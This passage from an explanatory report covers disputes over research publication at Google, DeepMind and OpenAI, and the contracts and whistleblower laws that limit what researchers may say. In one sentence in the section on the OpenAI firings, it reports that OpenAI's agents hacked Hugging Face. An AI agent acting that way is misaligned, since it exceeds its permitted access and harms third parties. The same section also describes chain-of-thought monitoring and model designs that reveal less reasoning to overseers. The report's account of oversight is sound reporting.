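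The team took 100 passages from each of the 18 combinations and searched the web for matches. OpenAI then checked the apparent matches against the training data. Of the 1,800 passages, 604 contained text that GPT-2 had memorised word for word, and the share was 67% for the best combination. The researchers recovered private individuals' names, addresses and phone numbers, as well as the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in only one training document. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more than smaller ones.

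According to Business Recorder, the researchers also found that a model could reproduce copyrighted material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. A person familiar with the matter said a draft described how such output could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The researchers removed the discussion of these legal risks after the company's reviews, and Google let them publish in mid-December.

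### Carlini's email and Google's reply

Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher and the paper's first author, called the lawyers' edits "deeply insidious" in an email to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February 2021. When academics write that something worries them and a Google lawyer makes them change it "to sound nicer", he wrote, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". Reuters saw the email, and the details appear in ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

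Google disputed this, saying it had no issue with the paper's topics but had edited the paper thoroughly because it had found some legal terms used inaccurately. Readers can partly check both accounts against the version the authors released on 14 December 2020.

| Change listed in Carlini's email | What the version of 14 December contains | Could a misused legal term explain the change? |
|---|---|---|
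| "Concerns" becomes "considerations" | The authors still write of "ethical concerns" | No |
| "Dangers" becomes "risks" | The conclusion still mentions "the dangers of memorization" | No |
| Delete "sensitive" | The word appears many times | Possibly, since privacy laws give "sensitive" data a special meaning |
| Delete "breach" | Extraction would "break data confidentiality" | Yes, since a breach can create legal duties |
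| Delete references to Google technology | The authors still discuss Gmail's autocomplete | No |
| Delete the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content | No Harry Potter page and no claim of infringement, but long verbatim passages of code | Only partly, since infringement is a legal conclusion but copying is a fact |

Google's explanation is reasonable for "breach", and for any sentence in which computer scientists said that a model had infringed copyright, because whether copying counts as infringement depends on legal questions that the experiment did not address. But "concerns" and "dangers" are ordinary words, so a lawyer who replaces them is not correcting legal terminology. Inaccurate use of legal terms also does not explain the deletion of Google's product names.

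Carlini's list also needs some caution, because so much of what he said the lawyers wanted removed is in the published text. One sentence begins with "Worryingly" and predicts that privacy leaks will become more common as models grow. The lawyers may have objected to these words only in particular sentences, Carlini and his co-authors may have won some of the arguments during those 100 exchanges, or the email may describe edits that the lawyers wanted in another version. It is unclear from the reported details which of these happened, and Carlini did not respond to Reuters.

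The passage about Gmail is the most surprising one to have remained after review. Carlini and colleagues note that Gmail's autocomplete feature was trained on users' private messages, so anyone who extracted unique passages from it would expose confidential text. They do not claim to have extracted anything from it, but they use their own employer's product as an example of what might go wrong. A reviewer who put Google's image above everything else would probably have removed it.

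The published copyright discussion, by contrast, does seem to have lost its legal argument and kept only the evidence. The researchers recovered a complete source code file of 1,450 lines, and found that the model almost never reproduced the authorship notice or terms of use that belonged with the code. They also reject a common belief that any copying by such models is "de minimis", or too slight to matter. Their source for that belief is a comment on intellectual property that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, submitted to the American patent office. A copyright lawyer could work out the legal implications from these passages, but a journalist or legislator probably could not. Including a page of Harry Potter as an example would have helped them.

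Carlini later made part of the argument himself in a 2025 essay on his website, where he goes through his privacy papers and explains what lawyers can conclude from each. He writes that the 2020 paper has a very important implication for them, which is that a model in some sense contains part of its training text. He published this implication more than four years after the paper, so the review did not keep it from the public permanently.

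### Tone, implications and results

The edits changed the papers in at least three ways, some more serious than others, though people on both sides of the dispute talked about tone.

Softening a paper's tone, as in replacing "dangers" with "risks" or editing the sentence about Google Translate, leaves the reader with the same facts and a milder impression of them. Changes that can look trivial individually could matter across many papers, because policymakers and reporters often read only an abstract or an introduction, where adjectives do much to shape their impression. The changes also take up researchers' time and annoy them, which may affect what they choose to study next.

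Cutting an implication, such as the legal passage in the extraction paper, leaves the finding in place but removes what the authors thought followed from it. This kind of edit is harder to detect, because the published paper contains no errors and no obvious gap. It is also easier for a company to defend, since journal reviewers often tell authors to drop speculation outside their field, and Carlini and his co-authors were not lawyers. But Google, unlike a journal, had a financial interest in whether language models infringe copyright. It was training large language models of its own, and anyone suing it might have quoted the passage as an admission.

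A result is suppressed when readers do not learn what the researchers found. The Harry Potter page is the closest known example among the three papers, since Carlini wrote that the lawyers required the authors to delete their finding about copyrighted content. But the suppression was incomplete. The paper still reported in full its main result, that a language model can reproduce its training text word for word, and described methods that others could repeat. Anyone who doubted whether the result applied to novels could have tested a model on one.

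The recommender paper does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Turning a list of harms into a list of benefits changed more than the tone, because someone who reads only the second list will not learn that the authors were worried about disinformation. But the 2021 version contains no experiments, and the authors took their claims about these harms from earlier publications, so the claims would remain in the literature even if reviewers stopped the authors from repeating them. Removing the mention of YouTube is more serious if the draft included details that only Google's employees knew. Reuters reported only that the draft mentioned YouTube, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

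Judging by their published versions, none of the three papers lost its central contribution. Google's reviewers softened criticism, removed mentions of the company's products from one paper and cut a legal argument from another. These changes interfered with research on the harms of AI, but they were much less severe than what Google attempted with the parrots paper.

### How far three papers can speak for the rest

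Dean counted more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, and they were among more than 1,000 research projects. Three papers are at most 1.5% of the responsible AI papers and 0.3% of the projects. Neither percentage is a reliable measure of how often Google interfered.

Reuters reported "at least" three cases, so the true number could be higher by an unknown amount. The total of 1,000 projects is a poor basis for comparison, because most of them probably had nothing to do with a listed subject and the policy had existed for only half of the year. A better basis would be the number of papers on listed subjects that researchers submitted from June onwards, which Google has not disclosed.

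How these cases came to light biases the sample in both directions. Leaks tend to come from disputes, so the known cases are probably worse than the typical one. But all three papers were published, which makes it possible to compare them with their drafts. Blocked papers and abandoned projects have no published text to compare, so the worst outcomes are the least likely to appear in a sample like this one.

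Outside co-authors may have made a difference, as they did with the parrots paper. The recommender paper had authors at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the non-profit Partnership on AI. Only four of the extraction paper's twelve authors worked at Google; the others came from universities, OpenAI and Apple. Reviewers may have been bolder with papers written entirely by employees.

In these three cases, reviewers at Google changed the substance as well as the style of papers about harm, in different research areas and within a few months. All the reported edits favoured the company, but nobody would have had a reason to leak a request for harsher wording. The cases don't show how many papers were changed this way that year.

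### The changes Google promised in 2021

Google's research executives addressed the complaints at a staff meeting in February 2021. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting, and two sources confirmed its content. Dean told staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who had joined Google from Uber in September 2020, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani said "We need to be comfortable with that discomfort", referring to research that criticises the company.

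Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, made the most concrete promise. According to ARY News, she said teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and help its authors navigate the reviews. Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June, and most papers would not need extra vetting. This is somewhat reassuring about the policy's reach, but with more than 1,000 projects a year, a minority could still mean hundreds.

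A questionnaire could remove one real grievance by telling authors early that a paper needs legal review, so they don't find out a week before a conference deadline. Clearer rules would also make it harder for a manager to invent an objection late in the process. But Carlini's complaint was about what lawyers did to the text. The reported promises did not limit which words lawyers could change, require them to give reasons in writing, or let authors appeal to someone outside the legal department.

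The recording shows what Google intended four months before its own deadline, but it is not evidence that the company followed through. Google DeepMind later embargoed some papers, which shows that Google did not settle on a lighter system for all its research, whatever happened to the questionnaire.

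## Disputes over publication at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Four years after Google promised its researchers a simpler review, scientists at its main AI laboratory said that publishing had become harder. By then Google was competing with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the disputes had expanded beyond papers on harm to include methods that a rival could copy and the company's position in political debates.

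These later disputes are harder to check than those of 2020 because most involve papers that were never published or never written. In the 2020 disputes, outsiders could compare Google's published papers with leaked accounts of the drafts.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI. The main new rules were a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

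Everything known about the case comes from one newspaper, whose report relied on seven people, a good number for a leak. The many articles that repeated the report added no sources. ZDNet Korea wrote that DeepMind had announced the rules itself. The Next Web attributed the information about the rules to the scientists, which is more likely because the original report relied on insiders.

Insiders also told the Financial Times that papers on generative AI had become almost impossible to publish, according to ZDNet Korea. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers and contributed to major conferences. Both statements could be true, because DeepMind works on many subjects, including protein structure, and could publish hundreds of papers while releasing very little about its main commercial model. A six-month embargo alone would cause one gap of about six months, after which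 papers would come out at the old rate. If the insiders are right, the approval requirements must have stopped more papers than the embargo did.

The scientists said DeepMind had held back a paper showing that Gemini, Google's main AI model, performed worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. They said it had also held back work analysing security weaknesses in OpenAI's technology. ZDNet Korea reports that people inside DeepMind worried this work would look like retaliation.

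DeepMind answered the second complaint by citing its responsible disclosure policy. Under such a policy, researchers who find a security flaw tell the maker privately and publish only after the maker has had time to act. DeepMind said it had released some security papers this way. This is a good reason to delay a paper, because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. It is a weaker reason for never publishing, and it does not fit well with the reported worry about retaliation. It also does not apply to the Gemini paper, which reported a comparison rather than a flaw that OpenAI needed to fix.

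Trade secrecy doesn't explain the Gemini paper well either. OpenAI could test both models itself, so a comparison would have told it little unless the paper described unreleased versions or private methods. Embarrassment is a more likely reason. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* treats both papers as examples of competitive strategy, which is fair in the broad sense that a bad comparison can reduce sales. But customers and regulators have a much stronger claim to know how well a product works than how it works.

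### What the embargo cost DeepMind

Some researchers said the rules damaged their careers, and ZDNet Korea reports that some left because of them. Scientists rely on publications to show other employers what they can do, and with even a six-month delay they can lose credit if another team publishes the same idea first.

The talent-data company Zeki later found that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12, according to Fortune (2026). Zeki's researchers said the tighter publication rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The timing is consistent with that but is only weak evidence that the rules caused the fall in retention, since pay and rivals' recruiting could also explain it. Of the people who left in the previous 12 months, 14% went to OpenAI, where researchers had made similar complaints, so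 that group probably did not move mainly for the freedom to publish.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, was more worried about what everyone else would lose. She doubted that under the new rules DeepMind would release another project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily as it had released that one. Her objection would stand even if the embargo never applied to a paper about harm.

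### The reported ban on discussing extinction

In September 2026, The Decoder reported a former communications employee's claim that DeepMind had banned discussion of the risk of human extinction from AI. This is one person's account, and someone in that job would probably know the rules for interviews and press material better than those for research papers.

A company-wide ban would be hard to reconcile with DeepMind's public statements. In the same week as the Financial Times report, it warned in a 145-page safety paper that human-level AI could arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2025). Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told a journalist in August 2026 that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to talk about it, according to Fortune (2026).

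All of this is consistent with a narrower rule, under which a company lets a few executives discuss a subject and allows it in approved papers, but discourages everyone else from raising it. DeepMind has also tried to distance itself from such a paper before, though it did not stop publication. After Vice covered a paper on AI ending humanity, co-written by Marcus Hutter, who held a position at DeepMind, the company said it had nothing to do with the work and declined to say whether it agreed with the conclusions.

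The 145-page paper also shows why general warnings are a poor test of a company's openness. A laboratory can warn that some future system might destroy humanity without criticizing the model it sells today. The Gemini comparison, though far less alarming, was about one of the company's own products.

### The transfer of Google's responsibility team

In 2026, Google decided to move DeepMind's 90-member AI Responsibility team to Global Affairs, the unit that handles government relations, lobbying and public policy. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian-language article that cites Quartz, the move was due to finish in early September. The team tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

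Several members worried that the move would limit their independence and their access to DeepMind's developers. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats. Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team, said its work, headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind would stay the same, and that the company would continue to support publishing the team's results externally. Google said combining its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence over its models and products.

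King's assurance is more specific than most company replies, and outsiders can partly check it by watching what the team publishes. Nobody has reported that the transfer changed a paper. The concern is that the head of a lobbying unit has to persuade governments to trust the company, and a finding that its chatbot harms some users makes that job harder. Such a manager could avoid these findings without editing any papers, by choosing which projects get staff and computing time. But managers at an AI laboratory also have a reason to avoid bad findings, because they want to release the model.

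### Helen Toner's paper

In the earliest OpenAI case covered here, chief executive Sam Altman objected in 2023 to an AI safety paper co-written by Helen Toner, then a member of the company's board. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, writes that Altman "laid into" Toner because the paper implicitly criticised OpenAI, and that this emerged after the board briefly removed him that November. Meyer gives the episode one sentence, with no named source and no reply from Altman, so it is weak evidence of what Altman or Toner said.

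Toner's job was to oversee the company, so this was not an employer reviewing an employee's paper. Altman had some reason to expect a director to raise her criticism with the board first. But a board responsible for safety is less useful if its members can't discuss safety in public. The reported pressure was a response to what Toner had written, so the case concerns the last point of control, what happens to the researcher afterwards. Employees who heard about it could reasonably have concluded that criticising OpenAI would be riskier for them than for a director.

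### Miles Brundage's reasons for leaving

Miles Brundage's account is the best first-hand evidence from OpenAI because he gave it under his own name. He worked there for more than six years, led its policy research, and then advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of work. He announced his departure in October 2024.

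In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its outputs "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. He had not always agreed with the company's approach to publication review. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but he wrote that for him "the constraints have become too much".

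The publishing constraints were one of several reasons Brundage left. He also lacked time for research he cared about, wanted to be less biased, and thought he had already given OpenAI much of the advice he had to give. He expected people to take his warnings about rapid progress more seriously if they came from outside the industry. He said it was hard to rank these reasons, but news articles made the constraints sound more central. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* presents them as the reason he left, and Meyer writes that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. Brundage mainly said that it was hard to cover some topics, and he did not say that anyone had removed a finding.

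Brundage may have softened his views in the post, since he was still an employee when he published it and Altman was among those who had commented on drafts. Meyer also notes that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's role over the years and was moving his economics team to its new chief economist, which may have contributed to his decision. However, Brundage credited his teams with influential publications on regulation and on the social effects of language models, and he still advised many people to work at OpenAI. He thought policy research was more likely than safety and security work to be better done outside.

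In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Meyer that Brundage's independent research would let him have a wider impact, but the statement Meyer quotes does not address publication review. OpenAI also offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or make him look less independent.

### The economic research team at OpenAI

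The next dispute centred on the economics team that Brundage gave up. In 2025, four people familiar with the matter told Wired anonymously that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said the change had contributed to at least two team members leaving, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

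Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 and joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangers to the public. In a farewell message quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he told colleagues that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo reports that he thought the team was already more or less working as an advocacy arm. Gizmodo's version is the stronger accusation, but the milder version is closer to the words eWeek quotes.

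Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal Slack message that Wired saw. He denied wanting the company to avoid hard subjects, but argued that because OpenAI releases AI as well as studying it, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that a company that finds a problem should help solve it. It could also mean that OpenAI should consider the consequences of publishing a result as well as whether the result is correct. Under the second reading, OpenAI could decide against publishing an economist's accurate finding that AI is replacing workers because of how politicians might react, even though the economist can't control their reaction.

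Rob Friedlander, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company suppressed research. He said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji, its first chief economist, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. A larger team can still publish selectively, so this did not address the critics' claim. Citing unfavourable findings that OpenAI had published would have been a better answer.

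The critics' case has a similar gap, because neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a particular study that OpenAI refused to release. It is therefore hard to rule out that managers rejected some weak drafts and that their authors blamed politics. The accusation is more plausible because Chatterji, according to Gizmodo, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so the economists worked under the executive responsible for the company's relations with governments. The team had recently published a finding that AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

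In 2026, OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply to its Economic Research Exchange, a programme that supports studies of AI's economic effects. It said its selection criteria would include rigour, feasibility and fit with the programme's priorities. Economists employed elsewhere have less to lose than OpenAI's staff if they report unfavourable findings, but OpenAI still chooses which questions to support.

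### Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft

Meta also reportedly tightened publication rules in 2025 at FAIR, its fundamental AI research laboratory. The new rules could resemble DeepMind's embargo, if product teams check papers for ideas that Meta wants to keep to itself, or Google's sensitive topics review, if policy or communications staff check them for criticism of Meta's services. An outsider would need to know who approves papers and what they look for to tell which purpose the rules serve.

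eWeek contrasts OpenAI's caution with the behaviour of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of white-collar work. The contrast is real, but it says little about publication review, because a chief executive doesn't need anyone's clearance to give a warning. Warnings can also help a company. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Even if Sacks was wrong, a company known for its candour about AI in general could still hold back a paper that embarrassed its own model.

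The number of disputes that reach the press is also a poor basis for ranking companies. Microsoft or Anthropic could have few because their reviewers are lenient, or because their researchers don't submit papers they expect reviewers to object to.

### Motives and points of control

Three motives recur in these cases: competitive secrecy, reputation and policy advocacy. The table gives the most likely motive for each case.

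| Case | Likely motive | Point of control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's embargo | Competitive secrecy | Timing | Seven scientists, through one newspaper |
| Gemini comparison | Reputation | Timing, perhaps permanently | The same newspaper report |
| Paper on OpenAI's security flaws | Caution about attackers, or relations with a rival | Timing | The same report, and DeepMind's reply |
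| Reported ban on extinction risk | Reputation | Topic and wording | One former employee |
| Transfer of the responsibility team | Policy advocacy, if the staff's fears are right | Topic | Several staff, and King's reply |
| Toner's paper | Reputation | Afterwards | One sentence in Meyer |
| Brundage's departure | Reputation, probably mixed with policy | Topic | His own signed account |
| OpenAI's economic research | Policy advocacy | Topic and release | Four anonymous sources and two internal messages |

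The evidence is strongest for the embargo and Brundage's frustration, and weakest for the reported ban and what Altman said to Toner. The motives are less certain than the events, because companies seldom explain a refusal publicly and may have more than one reason for it.

Wording plays a much smaller part in these disputes than it did at Google in 2020. No list of edits like the one in Carlini's email has become public. Reviewers may have stopped making such edits, or the people who saw them may not have disclosed them. But a company has less need to dispute a paper's wording if it steers researchers away from the topic or holds the paper for long enough.

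### Telling secrecy from suppression

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has withheld a paper to protect a method or to hide a harm. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' limitations, the adequacy of their protective measures and the level of risk (quoted in Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, keeping research private has become normal in the industry, so withholding a paper is no longer suspicious by itself.

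Once a withheld paper becomes known, outsiders can judge the company's reason by considering what a competitor would learn from it. A new training technique could save a rival months of work, while a test showing that Gemini lost to GPT-4 probably could not. Outsiders can also compare the paper with what the company publishes from similar data. If OpenAI can publish how much time its users save, confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold a study of job losses based on the same kind of records, though such a study might need different data or be less reliable.

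If a paper comes out after six months with its findings intact, that is some evidence for the company's claim that it was only protecting its competitive lead. But the delay can still do harm. If a newer model has replaced the one in the paper, the company can say that the problem no longer exists, and outsiders will have lost the chance to act while people were using the old one.

The hardest cases are those in which explaining a harm would also reveal a trade secret. Suppose researchers trace a model's dangerous medical advice to a particular source of training data. The company may truthfully say that its choice of data is a trade secret, and the paper would reveal that choice along with the harm it caused. Sometimes the researchers could report the harm without the cause, and a company that refuses to publish even that version is probably protecting more than its methods. But only people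 inside the company would know that anyone had proposed it.

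## What contracts and the law let researchers and evaluators say

Most of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from people who chose to talk, and their contracts limit what they can safely say. A confidentiality clause protects particular information, such as source code, unreleased test results or business plans, whether or not it embarrasses the company. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based on public information. For example, if a woman reads in a newspaper that her former employer's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, and then writes that the company was careless, she may have broken a non-disparagement clause without revealing anything confidential.

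Non-disparagement clauses affect research mainly after people leave a company, because the company can already use publication review to stop its employees from publishing criticism. That review ends when a researcher moves to a university, but a lifetime clause could still cover her next paper about her former employer's model.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety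 talent* reports.

The link to equity made the agreement unusually powerful. Enforcing an ordinary non-disparagement clause means suing a former employee, which is slow and draws attention to the criticism. OpenAI could put pressure on people without suing them, because those who refused to sign could lose their equity. The company also presented the agreement when employees were leaving, after they had earned the equity and had little left to bargain with.

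OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from their non-disparagement promises unless the company had made the same promise in return. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law offered little protection. It is hard to know how many people had kept quiet because of the agreement, since anyone who signed it took a risk by complaining.

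In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Robson reports that they asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risks with the public, the board, regulators or a suitable independent organisation, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. These two requests conflict when the dangerous fact is a trade secret. The signatories seem to have thought that the public's interest should then take priority, but only as a last resort.

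### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In October 2026, some Google DeepMind employees in Britain found that their contracts also barred them from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* traces the discovery to two resignations over Google's military work. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that "in principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He pointed out that it made no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger for which the law protects workers from retaliation.

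Current staff then checked their own contracts, and dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the part that applies after employment from the terms for new hires.

Both changes help, but neither amends contracts already signed. Existing staff have an executive's assurance, which a later executive could withdraw, and new hires still cannot disparage the company while employed. Staff told The Washington Post that Google should also delete the clause from existing contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

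Google can more easily defend the restriction on current employees, because they can raise a problem with the people able to fix it. The company said staff could take concerns to senior leaders through dedicated channels. But Kirsch said that he had objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. Google announced its new terms less than two weeks after he and Liguori went public.

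Nobody has reported that Google ever enforced the clause, and it did not stop Liguori or Kirsch from speaking. One employee doubted that it was enforceable and thought that, if it wasn't, its purpose must be to intimidate people. Such a clause can intimidate researchers whatever Google intended, because most of them would need a lawyer to find out which criticisms were safe. A researcher who follows a lifetime clause literally might never write a paper that an embargo like DeepMind's would only delay.

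### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said they had been doing their jobs and that the company was making people afraid to discuss safety with outsiders.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the most detailed account of what came before. The three had helped write a 2025 paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. People can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies discussed new designs for models that would write out less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid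 such designs, and by August Balesni and others had written a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni said he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit evaluator. METR was investigating how, in July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the logs.

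On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

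OpenAI's research leaders defended the firings on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. They wrote that the investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns and said the company forgave good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

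All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details or anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the company really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes Balesni as saying the three lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation". The researchers wrote in an open letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute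 their dismissals in open letter*.

Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear which rule Wang broke.

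The leak explains the timing of the investigation better than the researchers' warnings do, because it began soon after the article appeared, and the researchers had been warning colleagues for months. But this doesn't show that any of them was the source. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt, who also denies it. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without revealing more secrets or private details about former staff. It could still have told the researchers what they were accused of disclosing, though, and they say it did not. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule and that managers were less forgiving because of the warnings. Outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing the messages and the policy.

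The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but their fear would be reasonable, because nobody outside the investigation knows what he wrote to METR that was not allowed. He wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would also help a company that had a good reason to fire someone.

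### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. This left a gap for AI researchers because, as Sayidali and colleagues note, the risks that worried the signatories of the 2024 letter were not yet illegal. Newer laws and proposals fill part of the gap.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and some other failures | The employer, regulators and, under stricter conditions, the press |
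| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who can investigate or act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer and public authorities, and the public under certain conditions |
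| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities and "AI violations" | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |

Section 43J of the British act bears most directly on the DeepMind clause. It voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer insofar as the term would prevent a protected disclosure, as IBTimes UK explains. A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of the failures listed in the act. So a former DeepMind employee could report that a model endangered people's health, whatever her contract said. She probably could not rely on section 43J to argue that Google should turn down lawful military contracts, an argument close to Liguori's complaint.

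California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, prohibits contracts and policies that prevent covered employees from making the reports in the table. But it defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The act does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to, so it would probably not have protected Korbak's messages to METR. The three researchers' complaints inside OpenAI might have qualified if they reasonably believed that less readable models posed a danger of that size.

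Retaliation is also difficult to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. SB 53 helps employees in such disputes. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But this rule might not cover a report about a product that harms children one at a time, because such a product might not meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk.

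The EU directive gives the most protection to people who speak publicly. An employee may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not responded properly within the time limit, or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. Employers cannot remove these rights by contract. The AI Act extended the directive's protection to breaches of that act from August 2026. The employee must still be reporting a breach, and a disturbing research result may not count as one.

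The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, so an employee would not always have to identify an illegal act.

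Grassley's bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, so Grassley, a Republican, will lose the committee chairmanship that helped him promote it. The bill has supporters in both parties, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. But it is still unclear what Congress will do about AI, and states may move faster, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

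### A right to report is not a right to publish

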